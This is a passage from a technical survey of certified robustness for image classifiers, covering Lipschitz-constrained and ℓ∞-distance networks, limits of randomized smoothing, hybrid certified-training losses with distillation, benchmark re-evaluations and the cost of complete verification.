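For the 2-norm, a linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. In an orthogonal layer all the singular values are 1, so the layer rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The product bound therefore stays at 1 at any depth, and the signals do not fade. A layer with some singular values well below 1 and none above 1 would also be safe, but it would shrink part of the signal, and with it the margins.

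The two-unit example from earlier shows how much the norm matters. Its hidden units receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its margin is 3.5 − h₁ − h₂. The first layer is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2, so its 2-norm Lipschitz constant is √2. The output layer has the same constant, and the product is 2. At (0, 0) the margin is 3.5, so the certified 2-norm radius is 3.5/2 = 1.75, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

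In the infinity norm, a linear layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. The constant is 2 for the first layer and 2 for the output, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is 0.875. The true radius is 1.75 in this norm too. The certified radius is only half as large because multiplying the constants allows for both hidden units reaching their extremes at once, which they cannot do. Interval arithmetic loses precision for the same reason.

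An orthogonal layer with n inputs can multiply the infinity norm of a vector by as much as √n, so the loss of strength can be much greater in wide layers. Linear layers preserve the infinity norm of every vector only if they do nothing more than reorder its entries and flip some signs, so a stack of them could not combine two pixels.

Brau and colleagues divide methods for making layers orthogonal into three families. The oldest adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as a matrix W moves away from WᵀW = I, but the result is only nearly orthogonal. The second, which includes most methods, computes W from unconstrained parameters θ using a formula whose output is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. This is exact, but training must evaluate the formula and its gradient in every layer at every step. The third trains W directly and changes the optimiser to keep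 it orthogonal.

Ordinary training may leave a constrained network's scores so close together that its certified radii are valid but almost zero. Researchers therefore use losses that reward a margin of at least √2 L times the target radius.

### From small convolutional networks to two billion parameters

For several years these networks were small. A typical one from 2021 had 21 million parameters and certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at a 2-norm radius of 36/255, with 74.6% clean accuracy. LiResNet (2023), a deep residual network, brought the approach to ImageNet. Its training procedure repeatedly estimates each block's constant and adds the product of these constants to the loss as a penalty. BRONet (2025) builds orthogonal convolutions by working on an image's frequencies instead of its pixels, which requires arithmetic with complex numbers and a lot of memory.

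LipNeXt belongs to the third family. After each step, its optimiser multiplies a weight matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix (one that changes sign when transposed). This exponential is always orthogonal, so the weight matrix stays orthogonal. Because large networks train with small steps, Hu and colleagues replaced the exponential with the first few terms of its series. An update adds at most five matrix multiplications. Small approximation errors build up, so once per epoch the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

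Convolutions were the other obstacle. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution applied to one channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves lengths only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so they dropped convolutions. In each block of LipNeXt, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels at each position, a quarter of the mixed channels shift by one position up, down, left or right, and further orthogonal mixing follows. The nonlinear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Each block moves information by one position, so many blocks together spread it across the image. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

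The ImageNet results are below. Each network was trained separately for the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, for 1.0 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported | not reported |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
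| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 8 points higher than LiResNet's. At radius 36/255, the larger LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of BRONet with generated images, although it has more than 20 times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy improved more, by almost 5 points.

Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose fairly steadily with network size. On a subset of 400 classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-block network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, and going on to 128 added less than a percentage point. Interval-trained networks have not shown a similarly steady gain. On the much smaller CIFAR-10, however, a larger LipNeXt trained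 without extra data improved certified accuracy at radius 36/255 but lowered it at 108/255, from 45.9% to 43.3%.

Smoothing still achieves much higher certified accuracy. At radius 1.0, the diffusion method certifies 54.3% of ImageNet images and the larger LipNeXt 22.4%. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 already certified 49% at a radius of 0.5, more than three times as large as 36/255. A Lipschitz certificate, however, is certain and takes a single run of the network. Lipschitz certification is not yet an option for transformers, which now dominate image recognition. Their attention layers multiply functions of the input by each other, so no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Researchers have built modified attention layers with a known constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

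### What the certificates are worth in the infinity norm

Salman and colleagues turned their smoothed classifiers into infinity-norm defences by dividing the certified 2-norm radii by √d. On CIFAR-10, an infinity-norm radius of 2/255 requires a 2-norm radius of 0.435.

| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm radius 2/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained smoothing, converted | 86.2% | 68.2% |
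| Earlier smoothing with unlabelled data, converted | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| Convex relaxation, single network | 68.3% | 53.9% |
| Convex relaxation, cascade | 64.1% | 63.6% |
| Interval bound propagation | 70.2% | 50.0% |

Smoothing, a method built for the 2-norm, beat the best single-network infinity-norm defences of its time by more than 14 points. The cascade's figure is closer, but it is not a proven limit. The comparison favours smoothing somewhat, because Salman and colleagues used much deeper networks and picked the best of them at this radius, including some that had first trained on ImageNet or on 500,000 extra unlabelled images. Still, their 68.2% is higher than the 63.2% that MTL-IBP later certified on CNN7 at the same radius.

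On ImageNet, they reported 38.2% certified and 54.6% clean accuracy at 1/255, compared with 28.6% and 57.2% for Cohen and colleagues' classifier. The text gives the improvement in certified accuracy as 8.2 points, but these figures differ by 9.6. The conversion requires a 2-norm radius of 1.52 and they used 1.5, so the result strictly holds only for 0.99/255. No convex-relaxation figure existed for full-size ImageNet. The closest is the 8.7% that Xu and colleagues certified at 1/255 in 2020 on images reduced to 64×64. The two tasks differ in resolution and in the kind of guarantee, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

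The advantage disappears at larger radii. Covering an infinity-norm radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a 2-norm radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues list 24% certified accuracy at 1.75, or 25% with extra data. Interval bound propagation had already certified 32% at 8/255 in 2018, and Shi and colleagues certified 35% in 2021. The diffusion method does not restore smoothing's advantage at 8/255. With fine-tuning, it certifies 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at a 2-norm radius of 0.5, which is enough to cover 2/255, but only 35.5% at 1.0, and it must do worse at 1.74.

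The limit is lower on ImageNet. An infinity-norm radius of 2/255 requires a 2-norm radius of 3.04, just beyond the last column of the earlier table, where the best figure is 23.4%. With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, no vote can certify a 2-norm radius above 3.8, which converts to 2.5/255 in the infinity norm. The classifiers in that table therefore could not certify any ImageNet image at 3/255, even if they were robust at that radius.

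Lipschitz-constrained networks give even smaller infinity-norm guarantees when their 2-norm certificates are converted. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certificates at 2-norm radius 1.0 guarantee 0.66/255 in the infinity norm, and those at 36/255 guarantee less than 0.1/255. Both are smaller than one colour step, so these infinity-norm guarantees don't cover any change to an ordinary image file.

### Why noise weakens as the number of inputs grows

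With Gaussian noise, no proof that uses only the votes can remove the factor √d. The certified set is exactly a 2-norm ball of radius R, and the largest cube that fits inside it has an infinity-norm radius of R/√d.

As an example of what goes wrong, suppose f chooses between two classes by checking whether the average brightness of the image is above a threshold. The noise in d separate values mostly cancels in the average, leaving a standard deviation of σ/√d. An attacker who brightens every value by ε raises the average by the full ε, which is ε√d/σ standard deviations. At σ = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, that is 3.5 standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. The certificate must hold for every classifier consistent with the votes, and this one could be among them.

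Changing the noise distribution makes little difference to this argument. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent noise values follows a bell curve whatever the distribution of each value, provided its variance is finite.

Three papers from 2020 turned this into general limits. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues showed that when noise is drawn independently for each value from a broad class of distributions, the largest infinity-norm radius that smoothing can certify with a given amount of noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues allowed any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. They showed that to protect every base classifier at radius ε, the noise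 must have a variance in almost all pixels that grows in proportion to dε². In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues used the geometry of norms to show that, in high dimensions, methods that use only the votes cannot achieve useful certified accuracy beyond a radius proportional to 1/√d.

Certifying 8/255 on ImageNet from a 99% vote would require an impractically large σ of about 5.2, more than five times the whole range from black to white. The diffusion method's clean accuracy is already down to 60% at σ = 1.

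All these results assume that the certificate uses only the votes and is valid for every possible base classifier. A proof that used the weights of f could get around these limits, but it would have to analyse a large network, which smoothing was meant to avoid.

Cohen and colleagues observed that high-resolution images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. If a 224×224 image is just an enlarged 56×56 one, averaging each block of 4×4 pixels divides the noise by four, so σ can be four times as large. √d is also four times as large, so the converted infinity-norm radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore reduces this radius only to the extent that σ grows more slowly than √d. So far, σ has grown more slowly on ImageNet, where classifiers must tell a thousand classes apart, often by fine detail.

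### Networks built for the infinity norm

Instead of converting, a network can have a known Lipschitz constant in the infinity norm directly. Ordinary linear layers are poorly suited to this, as the two-unit example showed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced them with units that measure a distance. Each unit stores a list of weights w and a constant b, and computes

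max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If no input changes by more than ε, none of the absolute differences changes by more than ε, and neither does their maximum. Each unit therefore has Lipschitz constant 1 in the infinity norm, and so does a network with any number of layers of these units. The certified radius is half the gap between the two highest scores. The units need no ReLU because the maximum and the absolute values already make them nonlinear.

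These ℓ∞-distance nets avoid the product bound's main source of slack because their neurons never add up the entries of a vector, so the bound does not grow with layer width. The nets can also approximate any function whose Lipschitz constant in the infinity norm is at most 1, so the restriction does not in principle exclude a good robust classifier.

These networks are hard to train because only the input with the largest difference affects a unit's output, so gradient descent adjusts just one weight per unit and example. Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore began with a p-norm for a small p, which depends on every input, and raised p during training until the unit was practically computing the maximum. Their network certified 33.3% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* kept the architecture and raised this to 40.1% with a loss that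 combined cross-entropy, which guides the early stages of training, with a penalty on small margins. An improvement of almost 7 points from the loss alone suggests that difficult optimisation had limited these networks, as it had those trained on tight relaxations.

SortNet (2022), from the same group, addresses a weakness of the maximum, which ignores all but the largest difference. A SortNet unit sorts the differences from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1. Sorting two lists cannot increase the largest gap between them, so the Lipschitz constant is still 1. If all the weight is on the first position, the unit is the same as the earlier one.

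Sorting in every unit would be slow, so SortNet uses weights that allow training without it. The kth largest difference has weight (1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹, for some ρ between 0 and 1. Suppose training drops each difference at random with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. The largest difference is the maximum with probability 1 − ρ, the second largest with probability ρ(1 − ρ), and so on. These probabilities equal the weights, so the random maximum equals the weighted sum on average.

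SortNet certified 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 54.8% clean accuracy. Converted smoothing had certified 25% at that radius. SortNet's certificates hold with certainty, and each takes one run of the network. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, SortNet certified 18.2%, barely more than the best interval-trained network of Shi and colleagues. On ImageNet reduced to 64×64, it certified 9.5% at 1/255, less than a percentage point above Xu and colleagues' result from 2020, and its clean accuracy was only 14.8%.

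## 2022–2026: losses between attack and certificate, still on small networks

By 2021, interval training of ReLU networks had reached about 49% clean and 35% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A complete verifier can prove robustness for many images on which intervals fail, so researchers began to train networks for the complete verifier. They used losses between the attack's underestimate of the worst case and the intervals' overestimate. The true worst case can be higher than such a loss, so the verifier has to prove robustness after training.

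Current complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier first computes linear bounds on the margins. If these are too loose, it picks an unstable ReLU and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. It can process many cases at once on a graphics card.

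In the earlier two-unit example, with the margin lowered to 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, the true minimum was 0.5 but the triangle relaxation gave −0.5. Suppose the verifier splits on h₁. If h₁ is off, the margin is 2.5 − h₂, which is at least 0.5, so that case is proved. If h₁ is on, the bound is still −0.5, and the verifier must also split on h₂. Both resulting cases have a minimum of 0.5, which completes the proof. Three cases were enough here, but a network with hundreds of unstable ReLUs may need too many to check.

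### A small box around an attack

Müller and colleagues (2023) introduced SABR, which computes intervals over a small part of the cube instead of all of it. Training first runs PGD to find an attacked image. It then places a small cube of radius τε near that image, where τ is a number between 0 and 1. To keep the small cube inside the full one, SABR moves the attacked image to the nearest point x′ that is within (1 − τ)ε of the original in every pixel value. The loss is

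L(interval bounds over all z with ‖z − x′‖∞ ≤ τε)

With τ = 0, the small cube shrinks to the attacked image and SABR becomes adversarial training. With τ = 1, it covers the full cube and SABR becomes interval training.

In the original example, with margin 3.5 − h₁ − h₂, suppose the attack finds the point (1, 0), where the margin has its true minimum of 1.5. With τ = 0.1, the small cube is centred at (0.9, 0) with radius 0.1. Each hidden unit is at most 1.1, so the interval bound on the margin is 1.3. For any τ the bound is 1.5 − 2τ, which falls to the ordinary interval bound of −0.5 at τ = 1.

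The smaller cube reduces the slack that builds up from layer to layer, but it leaves out the rest of the full cube, so SABR misses the worst region whenever PGD does. SABR also multiplies the interval bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, which further weakens their influence.

### Weighted sums of the two losses

MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues (2024), reaches the same middle ground more simply, with a weighted sum:

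loss = (1 − α)·(loss on the attacked image) + α·(loss computed from intervals over the full cube)

In the example, the loss with two classes is 0.20 at the true worst case and 0.97 when computed from the interval bounds. With α = 0.1, MTL-IBP's loss is about 0.28. A related method, CC-IBP, takes the weighted average of the margins before computing the loss. Its margin is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1.3, which gives a loss of 0.24. In this example, that equals SABR's loss with τ = 0.1, but the two methods generally differ in larger networks.

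De Palma and colleagues called a loss "expressive" if one parameter can move it continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss without the loss ever decreasing. SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP all qualify. All three let the designer choose how much clean accuracy to give up for easier verification.

An earlier method, IBP-R, offered less control. It kept adversarial training and added a penalty on unstable ReLUs, based on the area of each unit's triangle in the convex relaxation, which is −ℓu/2 for an input ranging from ℓ to u. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) lists IBP-R at 62.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but only 27.6% at 8/255, well below plain interval training at the same radius.

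### Intervals first, then an attack

TAPS, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides the network instead of the cube. It carries intervals through the first part, f₁, and obtains a box of possible values at an intermediate layer. PGD then searches this box for the point that does most damage in the second part, f₂:

loss = max over ℓ ≤ z ≤ u of L(f₂(z), y)

where ℓ and u are the interval bounds on the output of f₁. The place where the network is split controls the balance. A split at the input gives adversarial training, and a split at the output gives interval training.

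Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the attack's underestimate in the second part can offset some of the intervals' overestimate in the first. This does not help in the two-unit example, where a split after the hidden layer gives a box in which both units can equal 2 at once. The attack finds that corner, and the margin is −0.5, the same as with intervals alone, because all of the overestimate arose before the split. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small cube, so the box at the intermediate layer is smaller.

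### How much interval loss each radius needs

The best balance depends strongly on the perturbation radius. Kaulen and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, and the networks whose settings they list had α between 0.001 and 0.002 at 2/255, but between 0.2 and 0.5 at 8/255. For SABR, τ was between 0.01 and 0.03 at 2/255 and between 0.3 and 0.5 at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, both parameters were close to 0.001, the lowest value the search allowed.

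At small radii, these methods are therefore close to adversarial training with a small weight on the interval loss. The interval loss can have more influence than its weight suggests, because loose intervals make it very large. At 2/255, the training attack in both De Palma's experiments and the tuned MTL-IBP networks covers about twice the test radius, unlike the attack in the formula. Such an attack can leave the test cube and find a higher loss than any inside it, so in practice the training loss need not lie between the two bounds.

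On an MTL-IBP network that De Palma and colleagues trained for 2/255, an incomplete verifier certified 51.4% of the test images and a complete verifier certified 63.2%. On their network for 8/255, complete verification raised the share only from 34.6% to 35.4%. Training at the larger radius has to rely much more on interval bounds, and simple bounds can then certify the network about as well as a complete verifier can. Leaving the proof to a complete verifier after training therefore gains little at the radius where certified accuracy is lowest.

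### Learning from an adversarially trained network

De Palma's 2026 method, CC-Dist, is designed to give a verifiable network some of the higher clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks. It uses knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network.

The teacher in CC-Dist is a CNN7 trained against PGD and then left unchanged. The student is another CNN7, which trains on the CC-IBP loss while also imitating the teacher's features, the values that enter the final layer. For each feature, let t be the teacher's value on the clean image. The student has a lower value a and an upper value b:

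a = (1 − α)·(feature on the attacked image) + α·(interval lower bound)

b = (1 − α)·(feature on the attacked image) + α·(interval upper bound)

The full loss is

CC-IBP loss + (5/w) × Σ max{(a − t)², (b − t)²}

where the sum runs over the w features. If a feature ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 and the teacher's value is 0.4, the penalty uses the lower end, which is further away, and adds 0.04 to the sum. The student therefore learns features that stay near the teacher's even when an attacker changes the image. The α is the same as in CC-IBP, so the imitation term shifts from attacks to intervals along with the main loss.

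The table shows averages over six training runs.

| Dataset and radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% | 55.2% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% | 43.9% | 26.5% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 13.6% | 14.1% |

Clean accuracy improved on all four benchmarks by more than the variation between runs. Certified accuracy also improved on three, but the difference at 8/255 was too small to separate from chance. Certified accuracy on reduced ImageNet is more than twice the 6.1% that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018, and clean accuracy rose from 16% to 28.6%. Most of that progress came before distillation, since CC-IBP without a teacher already certifies 13.6%.

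The same idea helped other losses. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding a teacher raised the clean accuracy of SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R by 1.4 to 1.8 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain was 2.7 to 3.1 points. At 8/255, De Palma found no significant gain for SABR or MTL-IBP.

How much the student benefits depends on the teacher's robustness. When De Palma replaced the CIFAR-10 teacher for 2/255 with one trained only on clean images, the student's certified accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.5%, below the 63.5% achieved without a teacher. The teacher does not need to be verifiable. In a test on 500 images at 2/255, the complete verifier certified 64.4% for the student and 1.2% for the teacher. The teacher's clean accuracy was nearly 7 points higher than the student's, so the student gained only part of the teacher's advantage.

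### Imitating probabilities instead of features

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, leaves the intervals out of the imitation. Its loss is

(1 − α)·KL(teacher's probabilities on the clean image, student's probabilities on the attacked image) + α·(loss computed from intervals)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The formula resembles MTL-IBP's, but the teacher's probabilities replace the correct label in the attack loss.

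Matching a teacher's probabilities gives training a finite target. With an ordinary label, the attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's margin grows. If the teacher gives probabilities of 0.90 to one class and 0.05 to another, the student matches that ratio when the difference in scores is log(0.90/0.05), about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with intervals. Their experiments do not isolate that explanation, since a teacher's probabilities also contain information about which classes look alike.

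They reported 65.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255. In a direct comparison using the same code and teacher, AD-CERT certified 65.2% at 2/255 and CC-Dist 59.8%, although CC-Dist's clean accuracy was 1.8 points higher. The true gap in certified accuracy is probably smaller, because De Palma's own runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.4% and the direct comparison used settings chosen for AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap and name the teacher as the main remaining difference. AD-CERT's best reported result is only about half a point higher than CC-Dist's.

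### Two re-evaluations

Small improvements are hard to interpret when every group tunes its own method. In *CTBench* (2025), Mao and colleagues implemented the main methods in one software library and tuned each with up to 250 trial runs. The tuning optimised certified accuracy alone. At 2/255, it raised interval training's certified accuracy from the 52.9% published by Shi and colleagues to 56.0%, and MTL-IBP's from 63.2% to 64.4%. The gap between the two methods fell from 10.4 points to 8.4, so part of the apparent progress since 2021 came from better tuning of the newer method.

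Choosing only for certified accuracy can lower clean accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues searched for a range of settings for each method and compared the resulting Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network found is higher on one of the two accuracies without being lower on the other. For each method and benchmark, an automated search ran 300 trials, guided by quick incomplete verification. A complete verifier then checked a selection of the best networks.

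The next table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. For each retuned method, it shows the network with the highest certified accuracy among those Kaulen and colleagues list. The TAPS row shows whichever of TAPS and STAPS certified more images. The CC-Dist row shows the single network De Palma used to compare with earlier work, so its figures differ slightly from the averages above.

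| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CTBench | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| IBP, retuned | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 31.9% / 21.8% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.3% / 60.9% | 49.7% / 34.8% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| SABR, retuned | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
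| TAPS, CTBench | 77.1% / 64.2% | 50.0% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 22.3% |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.1% / 64.6% | 51.9% / 35.7% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

At 2/255, replacing interval training with the newer losses raised certified accuracy by about 9 points and clean accuracy by 10 or more. The gain on Tiny ImageNet was similar. The newer losses and the distillation methods, however, differ little at 2/255. On Tiny ImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP, which uses no teacher, had a certified accuracy 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT, though CC-Dist kept the highest clean accuracy. Distillation may still help a fully tuned loss, but none of these comparisons tests that.

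SABR's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet varies widely with tuning. The original paper reported 20.5%, CTBench 21.0%, De Palma and colleagues 25.9%, and Kaulen and colleagues 28.9%. This spread of more than 8 points is larger than most of the improvements claimed for new methods on this dataset.

Older methods had suffered from the same problem. CROWN-IBP's published result at 2/255 was 71.5% clean and 54.0% certified accuracy, which retuning raised to 76.8% and 59.9%. One reason was that later studies had dropped the gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss during training. Kaulen and colleagues found that this shift and the final weight of the clean loss mattered a great deal for both CROWN-IBP and interval training.

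At 8/255, by contrast, the certified accuracies of IBP, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP in CTBench were all between 35.2% and 35.5%. Even in these retuned networks, certified accuracy has hardly moved since 2021, though clean accuracy has improved by a few points. All four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared had networks on the combined front, with IBP and CROWN-IBP giving the best guarantees at high clean accuracy. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.4% is still well above that of every ReLU network in the table. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this radius. The evidence is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because all these ReLU networks share one architecture and nearly all the methods train on interval bounds.

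Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little in any of these columns. Kaulen and colleagues trained selected configurations three times and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so they treated only larger differences as significant. Their search trained each configuration only once, which made lucky runs more likely to reach the front.

Tuning on the test set adds a bias that repeated training cannot remove. Kaulen and colleagues got worse trade-offs when they tuned on a fifth of the training images instead, but part of the drop may have come from having less data to train on. De Palma also tuned on the evaluation images, as earlier work had done.

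### The cost of complete verification

Verification has become one of the most time-consuming parts of this research. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the ten networks on MTL-IBP's CIFAR-10 front at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. That is about 131 hours per network on a machine with one H100 graphics card. The search that trained all 300 candidates took only 237 hours.

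A limit of 100 seconds reduced the total from 1,311 hours to 208, about a sixth. (Kaulen and colleagues call the saving more than tenfold, which doesn't match their own figures.) Some certified accuracies fell, but the networks on the front were mostly the same. A short limit is therefore enough to compare methods, and a long one mainly raises the final scores. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should now aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

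Average verification times reflect how much each loss relies on the verifier. At 2/255, verifying an image took 47 seconds for MTL-IBP's networks and 7 seconds for those trained on intervals. At 8/255, where both depend heavily on intervals, the averages were 12 and 14 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, they were 37 and 16 seconds.

De Palma's timings show the same imbalance on older hardware. Training a CC-Dist network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about four and a half hours on one RTX 8000 card, plus about 40 minutes for the teacher. Based on the first 500 images, verifying the test set would take about 30 hours. For ImageNet at 64×64, training took under four days, plus a day and a quarter for the teacher, and verification would take two weeks. De Palma acknowledges that such verifiers are too slow to check each input in a system that must respond in real time.

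### Wider, deeper and different networks

CNN7 has remained the standard partly because it makes comparisons easy, but the alternatives have also brought little clear benefit. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with four variants: one with half as many convolutional filters in each layer, one with twice as many, one with five layers and one with nine. The wide CNN7 gave very strong results over the whole range, but the standard version still supplied more than half of SABR's combined front, especially at high certified accuracy, and three networks on MTL-IBP's. A five-layer network also reached the fronts for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. They do not mention the nine-layer version when describing the best networks.

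These results may understate the benefit of size. The verifier had 300 seconds per image, and larger networks take longer to verify, so a larger network may be more robust than the verifier can prove in that time. A longer limit might favour the wide version.

De Palma also tried an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CC-Dist trained it successfully, but the complete verifier used in the main experiments did not support the architecture. Linear bounds certified 53.6%, slightly more than the 51.4% that an incomplete verifier had certified for the MTL-IBP CNN7 mentioned above, but clean accuracy was 6 points lower (74.0% against 80.1%). Nobody has measured how much a complete verifier would add to the ResNet's certified accuracy. The complete verifier also did not support a CNN7 that used a smooth activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, instead of ReLUs, and this network had a lower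 certified accuracy of 49.4%.

A larger teacher did not help either. On Tiny ImageNet, an 18-layer ResNet teacher had higher clean accuracy than the CNN7 teacher (50.9% compared with 47.2%), but its CNN7 student had lower certified accuracy (26.1% compared with 27.4%). The ResNet teacher had trained for 30 epochs and the CNN7 teacher for 100, so De Palma leaves open whether longer training would change the result.

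The three 2026 studies train only convolutional networks, on images of at most 64×64 pixels. The earlier results used for comparison also include no transformers or full-resolution ImageNet. The auto_LiRPA library can compute bounds for a transformer, but a useful result would also need training that keeps those bounds tight and a verifier that can handle the trained network.

If De Palma's training time for reduced ImageNet grew in proportion to the number of input values, training the student on 224×224 images would take about six and a half weeks on the same card. But CNN7 would have to change. On CIFAR-10, one fully connected layer holds about 16.8 million of the network's 17.2 million parameters, and at 224×224 that layer would need more than 800 million unless the network first shrank the image further.

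Verification would be harder to scale, since more pixels mean more ReLUs. Memory is already a constraint at lower resolutions. Kaulen and colleagues' verifier could process 1,024 cases at a time for a CNN7 on CIFAR-10 but only 16 on Tiny ImageNet. Whether a verifier can handle a network also depends as much on how the network was trained as on its size. Melis and colleagues ran a complete verifier for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten test images, and it certified none of them for any of their adversarially trained CNN7 teachers. The students have the same architecture, but the verifier certified most images for the CIFAR-10 student at 2/255.

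### More training images

The number of training images is a smaller obstacle than resolution. Reduced ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but one graphics card could still train a certified network on it in a few days.

In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found that adding artificially generated images to the training data improved the guarantees of Lipschitz-constrained networks but severely worsened those of MTL-IBP. This is only one case, and MTL-IBP's results depend heavily on tuning, so other settings might make better use of the images. De Palma notes that generated data can widen the lead in certified accuracy that Lipschitz-constrained networks already have over ReLU networks at 8/255.

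## 2023–2026: how certified networks fare under actual attacks

Certified accuracy counts only the images for which a verifier completed a proof, so a network may also withstand attacks on many other images. Most practitioners choose adversarial training, which gives no proofs but has a reputation for higher accuracy under attack. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) tested whether it deserves that reputation in both norms.

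### The same networks trained both ways

They used one architecture per dataset: a network with four convolutional layers for MNIST, the small ResNet used by Wong and Kolter's group for CIFAR-10, and the wide ResNet of Xu and colleagues for Tiny ImageNet. They trained each with adversarial training and with up to four certified methods, then ran AutoAttack at the norm and radius used in training. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail.

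The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, calculated from their error rates. The last column shows results for Shi and colleagues' improved version of IBP.

| Norm and radius | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter's relaxation | CROWN-IBP | IBP | Improved IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm, 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 50.2% | 47.4% | 52.4% |
| Infinity norm, 4/255 | 49.4% | 39.1% | 36.0% | 38.6% | 41.5% |
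| Infinity norm, 8/255 | 30.2% | 22.5% | 32.7% | 29.2% | 32.5% |
| 2-norm, 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% | 22.0% | 32.0% | 15.1% |
| 2-norm, 72/255 | 61.4% | 37.0% | 10.0% | 22.8% | 10.0% |

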